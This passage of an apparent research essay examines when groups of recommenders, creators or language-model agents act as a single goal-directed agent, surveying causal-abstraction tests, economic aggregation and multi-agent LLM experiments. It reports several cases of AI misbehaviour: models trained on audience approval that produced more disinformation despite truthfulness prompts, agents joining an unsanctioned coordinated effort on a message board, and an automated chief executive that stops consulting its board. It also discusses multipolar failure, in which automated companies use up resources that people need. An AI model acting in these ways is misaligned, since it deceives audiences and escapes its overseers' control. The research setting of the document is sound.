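Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictive model is an agent that does the same, and the average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. For random guessing, the average is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable. If nothing the mouse does affects a goal,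 its score for that goal is zero.

The score falls when a goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues placed an agent on a grid of 40 squares and enlarged the target area in stages. As more routes led to the target, reaching it became weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. If a platform's supposed goal were for people to watch something on most evenings, it would also score low, because many different feeds would have that result.

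If the goal is unknown, an algorithm can search through many possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence a user's preferences but doesn't know in which direction. The score depends on which variables the goals can refer to. If nobody recorded political opinions, a recommender that steers them could seem to have no goal.

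### Goals that fit any behaviour

At the opposite extreme, a constant utility function is compatible with any behaviour, because every action is optimal if all outcomes have the same value. A goal can also be invented after the fact, as with the trivial targets of optimising systems. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a thermostat stuck on one setting could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

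One remedy is to exclude a system's own actions from its possible goals. A recommender's goal could then concern what viewers do or believe, but it could not be to show the clips that it showed. Another remedy is to penalise complicated goals, so that an invented goal is accepted only if it predicts a lot. Somebody still has to decide which variables count as actions in the first case, and how heavy the penalty should be in the second.

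Abel and colleagues argue that such decisions are unavoidable. In their account, an agent must have a boundary and a goal, be the source of its own actions, and adapt its behaviour to what it experiences. An observer can judge each of these only relative to some prior choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. For boundaries, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, whether a rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive depends on whether the observer counts any change in output or only changes in the rule.

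The boundary is especially hard to choose for the ecosystem. Users' changing tastes are part of what the supposed agent does if users are inside the boundary, but effects on its environment if they are outside. Creators could also be placed on either side.

But it does not follow that any answer is as good as any other. The speed of a train also depends on a frame, since a passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, yet once someone chooses the platform there is a correct speed. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which seems too strong when one frame leads to much better predictions than another. They themselves mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing. (They also describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition and proof for later work.)

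### Replacing many agents with one

All these measures start with a single candidate agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses groups directly. Under its definition, a group is a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed predicts that behaviour successfully, regardless of whether the members share intentions or think about one another. Its distinctive requirement is that the predictions stay correct when somebody interferes with the system.

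Their test compares two causal models. The detailed one contains every member with its own goal, and the simple one replaces some or all of the members with a single agent. Two translations connect them. One, $\tau$, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, for example by adding up individual purchases to get a total. The other, $\omega$, does the same for interventions, so that a set of changes to individual incomes might become one change in total income. The simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one if, for every intervention $y$ that has a translation,

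$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid \text{do}(y)\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^* \mid \text{do}(\omega(y))\big)$$

$V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models, and "do" marks an intervention. The equation means that intervening on the real members and then summarising the result gives the same answer as making the translated intervention on the imagined single agent. It must also hold when nobody intervenes. If the members could settle in any of several equilibria, the single-agent model must give the same set of possible outcomes.

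Predictions based on a constant goal are never false, but they are also uninformative. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose way of acting changes in at least some circumstances.

### An actor and a critic

A standard design in reinforcement learning has two components. The *critic* is trained only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the *actor* is trained only to choose the action with the highest prediction. The pair seems to pursue reward, even though neither component has reward itself as its objective.

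A recommender could have this structure. In a simplified case, the actor shows a viewer either a calm clip or an alarming one, and the reward is that the viewer watches another clip afterwards. Calm clips make 20% of viewers anxious and alarming ones 90%. Anxious viewers carry on 60% of the time, but relaxed viewers only 10%. An accurate critic will predict

$$\text{calm: } 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20 \qquad \text{alarming: } 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.55$$

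so the actor shows the alarming clip. A single agent that wanted viewers to carry on would make the same choice. If the two rates are swapped, so that relaxed viewers are the ones who usually carry on, the predictions become 0.50 for calm and 0.15 for alarming, and the actor switches. The single agent switches too. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a two-action system of this kind the two models agree under every intervention that has a translation, so the actor and critic together count as one agent whose goal is the reward.

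An existing method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither component has an incentive to control the state its actions bring about, here the viewer's mood. But the single agent does, because mood affects whether viewers keep watching. A company that audited the two components separately could therefore wrongly conclude that its recommender had no reason to make anyone anxious.

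The result assumes that the critic has finished learning. After the rates are swapped, a real critic will keep making its old predictions until it has trained on enough of the viewers' new reactions. Until then, the single-agent model will mispredict what the recommender shows, so the pair can be one agent over a month without being one over an hour.

### Groups that cannot be non-trivial agents

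Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, which rules out a non-trivial collective agent without trying out every possible goal. It covers simple models in which every possible intervention corresponds to some intervention on the real members, and it has two main assumptions:

- Each member of the group follows a fixed rule. The rule can react to what the member observes, but the member never replaces it with another, whatever changes elsewhere.
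- The simple model keeps every distinction among the things that the group observes.

If both conditions hold, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent, because the group's combined rule can't change if no member ever changes its own rule. One example is a thousand bots that each post the same joke at noon, whatever anybody does.

The need for the second assumption is less obvious. Suppose a bot answers every English comment and ignores every Spanish one. If the simple model records only that a comment arrived, the bot will seem to become less helpful whenever the share of Spanish comments rises. An observer could mistake this for a change of strategy, though the bot's rule has stayed the same.

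The proposition does not rule out agency in the recommendation ecosystem, because most of its members change their rules. Creators change topics, engineers change weights and companies retrain their models. The proposition could still apply for short periods, such as the hours between two updates of a set of recommenders, if nobody in the group adapts in that time. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of a theory of when collective agency can emerge.

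### Five countries and a thousand citizens

For larger groups, an exact match between the two models is too much to expect, so the useful question becomes how large the errors are. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from their own country's pollution $q$ up to a point, and suffers from the total for the whole world, $Q$:

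$$\text{utility} = a\,q - b\,q^2 - d\,Q^2$$

The numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ differ from citizen to citizen. Interventions such as taxes or advocacy lower $a$ by different amounts for different people, and the countries then settle into a new equilibrium.

The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 random interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested the predictions on 500 new interventions. The baseline prediction was that pollution never changes.

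| Voting rule | Error with one agent per country | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | down 95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | down 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | up 9.3% |

Under VCG voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country picks the level that maximises their total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so each country behaves exactly like one agent by construction. The remaining error comes from the neural network, which had to learn the translation from examples. The median voting result is more informative because no such formula guarantees that treating each country as an agent will work, yet doing so still removed most of the error.

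The third rule picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. The simple model could not predict the outcome because it has no information about who was picked. One person is still in charge each time, since the country does exactly what that person wants, but the assumption that the country's preferences stay the same from one draw to the next fails. Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism in this simulation and offer it as a proof of concept.

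The test concerned whether each of the five countries is one agent, not whether all five together are. The equivalent finding for feeds would be that Meta is one agent and the company behind TikTok is another, which few people would dispute. The same method can also test whether a group of rivals is one agent, and the three creators who share two topics are few enough to test by hand.

### The three creators as one agent

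Here, an outcome is the number of creators on each topic, regardless of which creator is where. The imagined single agent assigns all three creators at once. The table compares two possible goals for this agent, the potential function and the total audience served.

| Audience for A, B | What the creators do | Maximising the potential predicts | Maximising audience served predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
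| 18, 5 | All on A | All on A (33 against 32) | One on B (23 against 18) |
| 18, 7 | One moves to B | One on B (34 against 33) | One on B (25 against 18) |
| 24, 7 | All return to A | All on A (44 against 43) | One on B (31 against 24) |

When topic B's audience rises from 5 to 7, one creator leaves the 6 viewers available on A for the 7 on B. The potential predicts this move. Audience served also predicts a creator on B when B has 7 viewers, but it wrongly predicts the same split when B has only 5. An observer who had seen only the middle row could not tell which goal fits, so a single successful prediction is weak evidence.

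Leaving ties aside, the potential gives the right numbers for any two audience sizes, because in this game only its highest value is an equilibrium. The trio therefore passes the test as one agent that maximises a quantity none of its members cares about. The five polluting countries could pass in the same way. Suppose each country's utility is $12q - q^2 - Q^2$. In equilibrium each pollutes 1 unit, for a total of 5, and has a utility of −14. A world agent that maximised the sum of the countries' utilities would choose a total of about 1.15, which would give each country about 1.4. So the world fails the test with that goal. It passes with a different one:

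$$\sum_{c=1}^{5} \left(12\,q_c - q_c^2\right) - Q^2$$

This is a potential function for the game, and its maximum is at 1 unit each. It includes the damage from pollution only once, although five countries suffer it. We can predict what these rivals will do by treating them as one agent, but that agent's goal is a by-product of their failure to cooperate.

A group with a potential function can still fail the test, because players who move one at a time can stop at a local maximum below the highest one. Take the version of Ana and Ben's game where a lone bait title draws only 45 viewers. If we set the potential to 0 when both use plain titles, it falls to −5 when Ana alone tries bait and rises to 5 when Ben follows (assuming, as before, that he would get 30 viewers with a plain title). A single agent maximising the potential would always choose bait for both, but Ana and Ben may stay with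 plain titles indefinitely, so the one-agent model fails to predict what they do.

Two players with exactly the same goal can still fail the test, even though rivals can pass it. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players with the same utility, which is 1 if both choose the first option, 2 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. A single agent would always choose the second option for both players and get 2. Two players who each make a best response to the other can stay at 1, because neither gains by switching alone. They pass the test only if each chooses as though the other will adapt.

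Passing the collective test is probably not enough for agency in the ordinary sense, and Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. A marble in a bowl seems to pass too. If somebody reshapes the bowl, the hypothesis that the marble has the goal of being as low as possible correctly predicts where it will stop, provided that the new bowl has only one low point. The physical stance predicts this just as easily. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison, but the collective test does not. For the trio, the rival description is that each creator goes wherever there are more viewers. It gives the same predictions and also explains which creator moves and why the trio can end up worse off.

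The simple model also leaves out interventions on part of the group. If it represents the choices of all three creators as one decision, nothing in it corresponds to banning one of them. To predict the effect of a ban, an observer would have to describe it another way, for example as a limit on the single agent's options.

### The representative consumer

Economists have debated a similar simplification for decades. Many models of a whole economy treat all consumers' choices as those of one "representative" individual who maximises a single utility function. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argues that this is unjustified even when every real consumer is a perfect maximiser, and that it leads to conclusions that are "usually misleading and often wrong".

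One person spends 50 a month on concert tickets and another spends 50 on games. Tickets and games cost 10 each, so together they buy five tickets and five games. If a tax moves 20 from the first person to the second, they buy three tickets and seven games. Their total income and the prices are the same as before, so a single consumer with that income would have no reason to buy anything different.

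A group's choices can also contradict one another when nobody's income changes. For example, Fay and Gus each have 4 to spend. Fay always buys two films and spends the rest on albums, while Gus always buys two albums and spends the rest on films.

| Prices | Fay buys | Gus buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film 2, album 1 | 2 films | 1 film, 2 albums | 3 films, 2 albums |
| Film 1, album 2 | 2 films, 1 album | 2 albums | 2 films, 3 albums |

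Both behave consistently, but together they buy more films when films are expensive than when they are cheap. At the first prices, the second basket would have cost them 7 out of their 8, and at the second prices, the first basket would have cost 7. A single buyer would therefore have to choose each basket over the other with money to spare, and no stable preference between the two explains both choices. The only goals that fit are empty ones, such as being indifferent to everything. A group of rational people can therefore fail the one-agent test.

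Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, work out when a population has a representative whose preferences have the same structure as its members'. The conditions are strict. For example, people's utility must be linear in what they receive, so each extra unit must benefit them as much as the last. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of varied households that face limits on borrowing and insurance and can't freely adjust how much they work. To explain its total employment, consumption and wages as the choices of one household, they would have had to give that household strange preferences, or ones that change over time. Economists often find the same with US data. A goal that has to be revised whenever the data change is little better than one that rates every outcome equally,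 because it can't be used to predict what will happen next.

The simplification also hides what happens between people. Kirman argues that unemployment is a failure of coordination between people, and that a model with one person in it is badly suited to studying it. He concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". The countries with VCG voting show that aggregation can work when an institution combines preferences suitably, but markets and feeds contain no such vote. Feeds also have the problem of the two shoppers. If teenagers watched more and their parents watched less, the videos people watch would change even if the supposed single viewer's total time stayed the same.

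### What a test on real platforms would need

Before testing, researchers must specify which platforms, users and creators the system includes, which outcomes they will predict and what goal they propose, just as they must specify an optimising system's target in advance. For example, they could test the claim that the large video platforms together maximise total viewing time.

The test then needs interventions for which rival goals predict different responses. Suppose Instagram had a button that let people continue a series of clips on TikTok, and trials found that it added five minutes a day to total viewing but took three minutes away from Instagram. A single agent that wanted to increase total viewing would keep the button, whereas Meta, if it were a separate agent, would remove it. An improvement in phone screens that raised viewing on every app would not distinguish the two models,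 because both predict that every company would welcome it.

The people affected must also know about the change and have time to respond, so feed experiments on a small share of users are not enough. The companies would have to change payments or rankings for whole countries, or for closed groups of creators and viewers, and keep the changes in place until behaviour settled. Even then, the test might not work for a contest between spammers and moderators, because the method compares equilibria and such a contest might never reach one. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models do not represent learners that keep cycling.

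No company has all the necessary data. Researchers would need to follow the same creators and viewers across several apps and record what each platform showed, what it paid, and when it changed its weights. To compute MacDermott and colleagues' measure, an observer also needs more than past records and must be able to try different ways of acting in the same environment.

Getting enough interventions is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The simulated countries provided 1,500, while the real ecosystem offers only an occasional ban, a few long outages and some large changes to ranking. With so few, a flexible model could fit a goal to all of them by chance. The proposed goal would therefore need to have almost no adjustable parameters and to predict the effects of new interventions better than both the assumption that nothing changes and a model in which each company pursues its own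 viewing time.

A test on the creators of one platform is more realistic, because one company controls the payments and holds the logs. The live experiment by Yao and colleagues used roughly the right design, keeping small groups of creators and users apart from everyone else. To test for a single goal, the company would need to run many such groups with different payments for each topic, for much longer than three weeks. It could then fit the goal on some groups and check whether that goal predicts what creators in the other groups choose to make.

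## Groups of language-model agents as a comparison case

Researchers can rerun a group of language-model agents hundreds of times with different rules, which nobody can do with the recommendation ecosystem. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to interpret a situation and choose what to do next. Such agents can write posts, browse feeds and shop, as in the simulated markets with user agents, so they could take over many of the roles that people now play in the ecosystem. They can also send one another their plans, whereas Instagram's recommender can't send X's recommender anything and influences it only when somebody copies a clip from one app to the other.

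Whether this brings a group closer to being one agent depends partly on whose goals its members serve. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The three have different jobs but no goals apart from the shared one, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. Profit-seeking agents in a market can each pursue their own objective even when this damages the market. Lee and colleagues use the word "society" for a large, lasting population of such agents under common rules. In their view, when trading algorithms follow fixed strategies, the members of the society are the firms that run them, not the algorithms. With most recommenders, too, the members are arguably the firms that run them.

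### Acting alike and working together

Suppose ten agents that post about cooking all begin to praise the same garlic press. They may run on the same language model, which tends to recommend that press. One agent may have praised it first, and the others may have copied the message. Or the ten may be running a campaign, in which some write reviews, some answer doubters and some look for new audiences. An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by changing the group.

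| Explanation | Keep the agents apart | Change one agent's message | Stop one agent from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | They still praise the press | The others carry on as before | The others carry on as before |
| Contagion through messages | Most never mention it | Its readers repeat the new message | The message may spread less |
| Division of labour | They duplicate some jobs and miss others | The others adjust their own parts | Another agent takes over its job |

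A division of labour requires the members of a group to do different things and to adjust to one another in a way that serves the common result. Ten agents that each write about a different vegetable meet the first condition, but they may be unaware of one another.

### A guessing game without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for this with a game in which ten agents each name a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see the other guesses or know how many agents are playing. To win, they have to behave differently from one another. If all ten always named the same number, their total would be a multiple of ten, so with a target of 253 they could swing between 250 and 260 for ever.

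Riedl measured this with *information decomposition*, which divides up what several sources reveal about an outcome. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the choices of two agents, $Y$ the outcome, and $I$ the amount that the choices reveal about the outcome, in bits:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{redundancy} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergy}$$

Redundancy is the information about an outcome that an observer could get from either of two agents' choices, unique information is what the observer could get from only one of them, and synergy is what the observer could get only from both together. Suppose two agents each choose high or low at random, and the pair wins if exactly one chooses high. Seeing one choice tells an observer nothing about whether they won, but seeing both is enough to know, so the whole bit of information is synergy. Now suppose the second agent always copies the first,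 and the outcome is whether the first chose high. An observer can learn the outcome from either choice, so the whole bit is redundancy.

Clones can therefore be perfectly coordinated and still have no synergy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue more generally that parts must differ in some way to complement one another. They also acknowledge that researchers define redundancy in several ways, some based on incompatible principles, so the amount of synergy depends partly on the definition.

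One of Riedl's tests looks for synergy over time. If $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is the guess of agent $k$, the test calculates

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

A positive value means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately.

Riedl ran 600 groups of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. To find out how much apparent synergy would arise by chance, Riedl then scrambled the records by mixing up which agent had made which guess or by shifting agents' histories in time.

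Synergy was above chance under all three prompts. This included the plain groups, which showed little coordination, so synergy alone does not show that agents are working together. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups. Individually, only about 3.5% of groups passed the test described above, fewer than the 5% that would pass a well-calibrated test by chance.

Other measures did differ between the prompts. Under the third prompt, but not the first two, the guesses of three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error. More groups also had agents with steady roles, such as always guessing lower than the rest. Yet groups with the third prompt did not win significantly more often. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the two together did. Riedl interprets this to mean that a successful group needs members who share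 an aim and contribute different things.

This is evidence of a modest division of labour, which arose without messages between the agents because feedback on the total gave them enough to adjust to. But Riedl gave every agent the aim of hitting the target, so the groups resemble the coding team more than the market. The experiment does not show how a group could acquire a goal that its members lack.

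### Conventions that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), the agents had no group goal. Two agents, drawn at random from a population of 24, each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and its prompt did not mention a wider population. Whole populations still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four language models tested. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

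Such a population is an optimising system by Flint's definition, since it reaches agreement from many starting points and a few dissenters usually can't overturn that agreement. Ashery and colleagues measured this resistance by adding agents that always gave a different letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up from 2% to 67% of the population before everyone else switched. Yet each agent was only trying to match its next partner, much as Ana and Ben each try to win viewers, and none was aiming for universal agreement.

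The populations also had preferences that a simple test of one agent would miss. When the only letters were Q and M, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, too close to half to count as a bias. But their populations settled on M more often than on Q, because of how agents reacted to failed matches. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M in 85% of cases. After failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q in only 45%.

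Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias. The agents' first choices are unbiased, but each agent's reaction to failure is lopsided, which a researcher can detect by giving a single agent an invented memory. In the population, agents go through the run of failures that triggers this bias, and repeated encounters then turn a slight preference into unanimity.

The experiment shows contagion, because after a mismatch an agent nearly always switched to its partner's letter. Every agent in a population ran on the same model, and that model influenced which letter won. There was no division of labour, as all the agents ended up doing the same thing. Critics have called emergent behaviour in language models "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the models might be reproducing experiments from their training data. Ashery and colleagues responded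 in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Leakage could explain why the agents converge, but it is harder to see how it would explain why they prefer M to Q.

### Models trained to win an audience

Creators compete for attention instead of trying to match one another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and another language model played 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred and, in the method shown below, also on the audience's comments.

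They compared each trained model with its original version on new subjects. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misleading content, meaning misrepresented products in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
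|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

El and Zou's headline figure comes from the largest change, a 188.6% increase in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. One of the posts reported 80 deaths in a bombing for which the news article gave at least 78. Misleading content became more common in five of the six rows, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition for this audience did not always reward falsehood. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or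 56.2%.

None of these models exchanged messages or divided any work, so the experiment shows neither contagion nor a division of labour. A shared model can't explain the pattern either, because Qwen and Llama are different models and mostly changed in the same direction. They did share an audience, and similar pressure can make separate agents behave alike, as it does when Ana and Ben both turn to bait. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the agents the same and changing what the audience rewards.

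If thousands of creators then used the same trained model, its exaggerations would appear in all their posts at once. An outsider might mistake this for a coordinated campaign, although the only common cause would be one company's training run.

### Coordination or parallel posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Hundreds of thousands of agents joined in early 2026, and the press reported that machines were forming religions and governments. Some of the content behind these reports did not come from agents. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anybody with the right access key could post as a registered agent, and a researcher found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

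Two studies suggest that agents post in parallel rather than respond to one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on, and the results were much the same for random posts from the same day. Votes had no measurable influence either, since agents' posts did not become more like their own most popular ones. *Interaction Theater* (2026) reports that 65% of comments shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post above them, and that only 5% belonged to a threaded conversation.

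In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) found that agents rarely worked together. Of 60,045 technical discussions among some 90,000 agents, 164 had at least three agents working on a problem for half an hour or more. Only 6.7% of these group discussions reached the study's pass mark, and their average score was well below that of similar threads by a single agent. The scoring was crude, giving points for containing code and tests, and Yee and Koh accept that groups may have gathered around harder problems.

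They also counted more than 10,000 "cascades", in which a phrase appeared in the posts of one agent after another. These may not be contagion, because a phrase could be as short as two words and the data don't record which language model each agent used. Two agents on the same model could produce the same phrase without either having read the other's posts.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied the first month of activity by 148,000 agents and found, in contrast, that agents responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of their communities. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, suggest how part of this finding could fit with the negative results. They followed Moltbook for 100 days and examined 42 of its communities closely. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in eight, while the vocabularies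 of different communities generally drifted apart. But long-standing members hardly changed how they wrote. Newcomers tended to join communities whose style already matched theirs, and those who fitted in stayed active for longer.

A community can therefore develop its own style through who joins and who leaves, even if no member learns from another. This sorting is easy to mistake for contagion. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof that observational data on a social network generally can't separate the two, so an experiment that changes the messages is much more informative.

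*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that what the agents had to do may explain the disagreement about Moltbook, which gave them a place to talk but no task that depended on their talking. It also notes that even in a study that found the conversations hollow, this changed when the agents received different instructions, much as Riedl's groups became better integrated with a different prompt. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes hundreds of OpenAI agents that did have a demanding task. In July 2026 they joined a single unsanctioned effort and coordinated it on a message board.

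### What direct messages could change

Shopping and viewing assistants could use messages to share out work that no user wants to do alone. In the earlier example of 100 viewers and an untested kind of clip, 100 assistants could agree to take turns trying new kinds. Over 100 such trials, each user would lose 2 once and gain 0.5 each time, for a net gain of 48. This division of labour would depend on honest reports. Contagion could also undermine it because, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite, language-model agents tend to follow confident peers when they are unsure themselves. If one assistant confidently praised a bad clip, the other 99 might repeat the mistake.

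Competing creators may gain nothing from only sharing their plans. With audiences of 18 for topic A and 5 for topic B, all three creators end up on A with 6 viewers each. If they are language-model agents, one could offer to cover B, but it would then have 5 viewers and could get 6 by breaking its word. If the three could also commit to pooling their earnings, each would receive the equivalent of a third of the 23 viewers, or about 7.7, and the agreement would be worth keeping. People can make agreements like this too, but the difference would be how easily and quickly large numbers of agents could negotiate them.

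An observer could detect such an agreement without reading the messages, because one creator would stay on B. Serving the largest total audience, unlike the potential function, would then be a goal that all three hold and act on together. This would come much closer to what List and Pettit require of a group agent.

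## What the answer changes for intervention and responsibility

A platform that wants something from the three creators can bargain with them as a group if they have agreed to pool their earnings. Otherwise, it has to change what each of them earns from each topic. Nobody can sign an agreement on behalf of the whole recommendation ecosystem, so regulators must either correct its members one at a time or change the conditions under which they all compete.

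### Whether aligning each part is enough

AI researchers call a system *aligned* if it does what the people it works for want. In 2021 Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about whether aligning each system separately would prevent the harm that many systems can do together. They were discussing Critch's imagined economy of automated companies, which eventually uses up the resources that people need to survive. Critch's argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* runs roughly as follows:

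1. Companies that automate quickly win business from companies that hold back.
2. If one company holds back, others take over its part in the process.
3. So aligning or shutting down one company or AI system will not stop the process.
4. Stopping it therefore requires a change in the conditions of competition, so that holding back costs less.

Critch considers both kinds of intervention, including work on individual systems, valuable and arguably necessary. He compares the two approaches with chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways.

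In the discussion below the essay, Christiano asked at what point a company that truly served its shareholders would start to act against them. His reasoning can also be set out in steps:

1. An aligned company can automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any other.
2. Looking after its owners costs it only a small part of what it produces.
3. So competition does not force it to harm them.
4. If companies do end up harming their own shareholders, some of their systems must have stopped serving them, and those systems are what needs fixing.

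Christiano supports the claim about cost with an example. If savers on average put aside 99% of their income and one saver puts aside only 95%, that saver's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (A simple compound-growth calculation gives a fall of about a third, which makes his case stronger.)

Critch replied with the example of a board that tells its automated chief executive to stop consulting it on decisions, because this slows the company down. Every board wishes the others would stop giving this instruction, but they never reach an agreement. Christiano answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

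Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, while Christiano counts the drifting system as a plain failure. The rest of their dispute is about how much a company loses by holding back and how likely rivals are to reach a bargain. Christiano accepts that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining. Another participant argued that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown if their AI advisers warned them that the alternative was extinction, but feeds are unlikely to produce such a clear warning.

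### When one platform changes its ranking

Suppose Instagram stops ranking by predicted engagement while its rivals continue to, and the average user's time on it falls from 60 minutes a day to 45. The change could fail because users spend those 15 minutes on rival apps, or because Meta loses revenue and restores the old ranking.

The evidence that users would move to rival apps is weak. When Aridor blocked Instagram on people's phones, other social apps gained less than a fifth of the lost time. At that rate, rivals would gain under 3 minutes and people would spend at least 12 minutes less on feeds. But Meta would lose advertising revenue whether or not rivals gained those minutes, so the new ranking might not last even if it worked well.

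Christiano's argument covers harm to the people a system works for, who in this case are the company's shareholders. A feed that ranks by engagement may never act against them, even if it harms some of its users. Aligning every feed with its owners would therefore not prevent that harm.

Suppose instead that every student had a recommender that served only that student. As long as the student's friends stayed on TikTok, the recommender might well suggest staying too. Yet most of the TikTok users in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would have paid for everybody to quit. Even if each recommender worked as intended, most of the students would still be in a situation they disliked and could end only by a joint decision. The evidence from feeds therefore supports Critch's conclusion that aligning each part is not enough, but it gives less support to his premise that rivals will take over whatever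 one company gives up.

### What each intervention assumes

| Intervention | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One platform changes its objective | The platform controls the outcome and can afford the change | The company loses revenue and changes back |
| Common rules for all platforms | An authority can bind every company that might fill the gap | Users or companies move outside the rules |
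| Ranking services separate from platforms | Users can tell which service is good for them | The services compete for attention as platforms do |
| Organised action by users | Enough users join, and the platform learns from what they do | The platform profits from the protest |

Changing one platform's objective works best when the people it affects cannot move to another platform. In Xu and colleagues' simulated marketplace, a recommender that served customers was enough to end high prices, but the sellers had no other marketplace to use. Creators who dislike a new ranking on Instagram can post to TikTok instead.

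A rule that applies to everyone removes the penalty for changing first, and it works without anyone becoming more principled. If a rule bans bait titles for Ana alone, she gets 30 viewers and Ben gets 70. If it bans them for both, each gets 50, which is 10 more than when both use bait.

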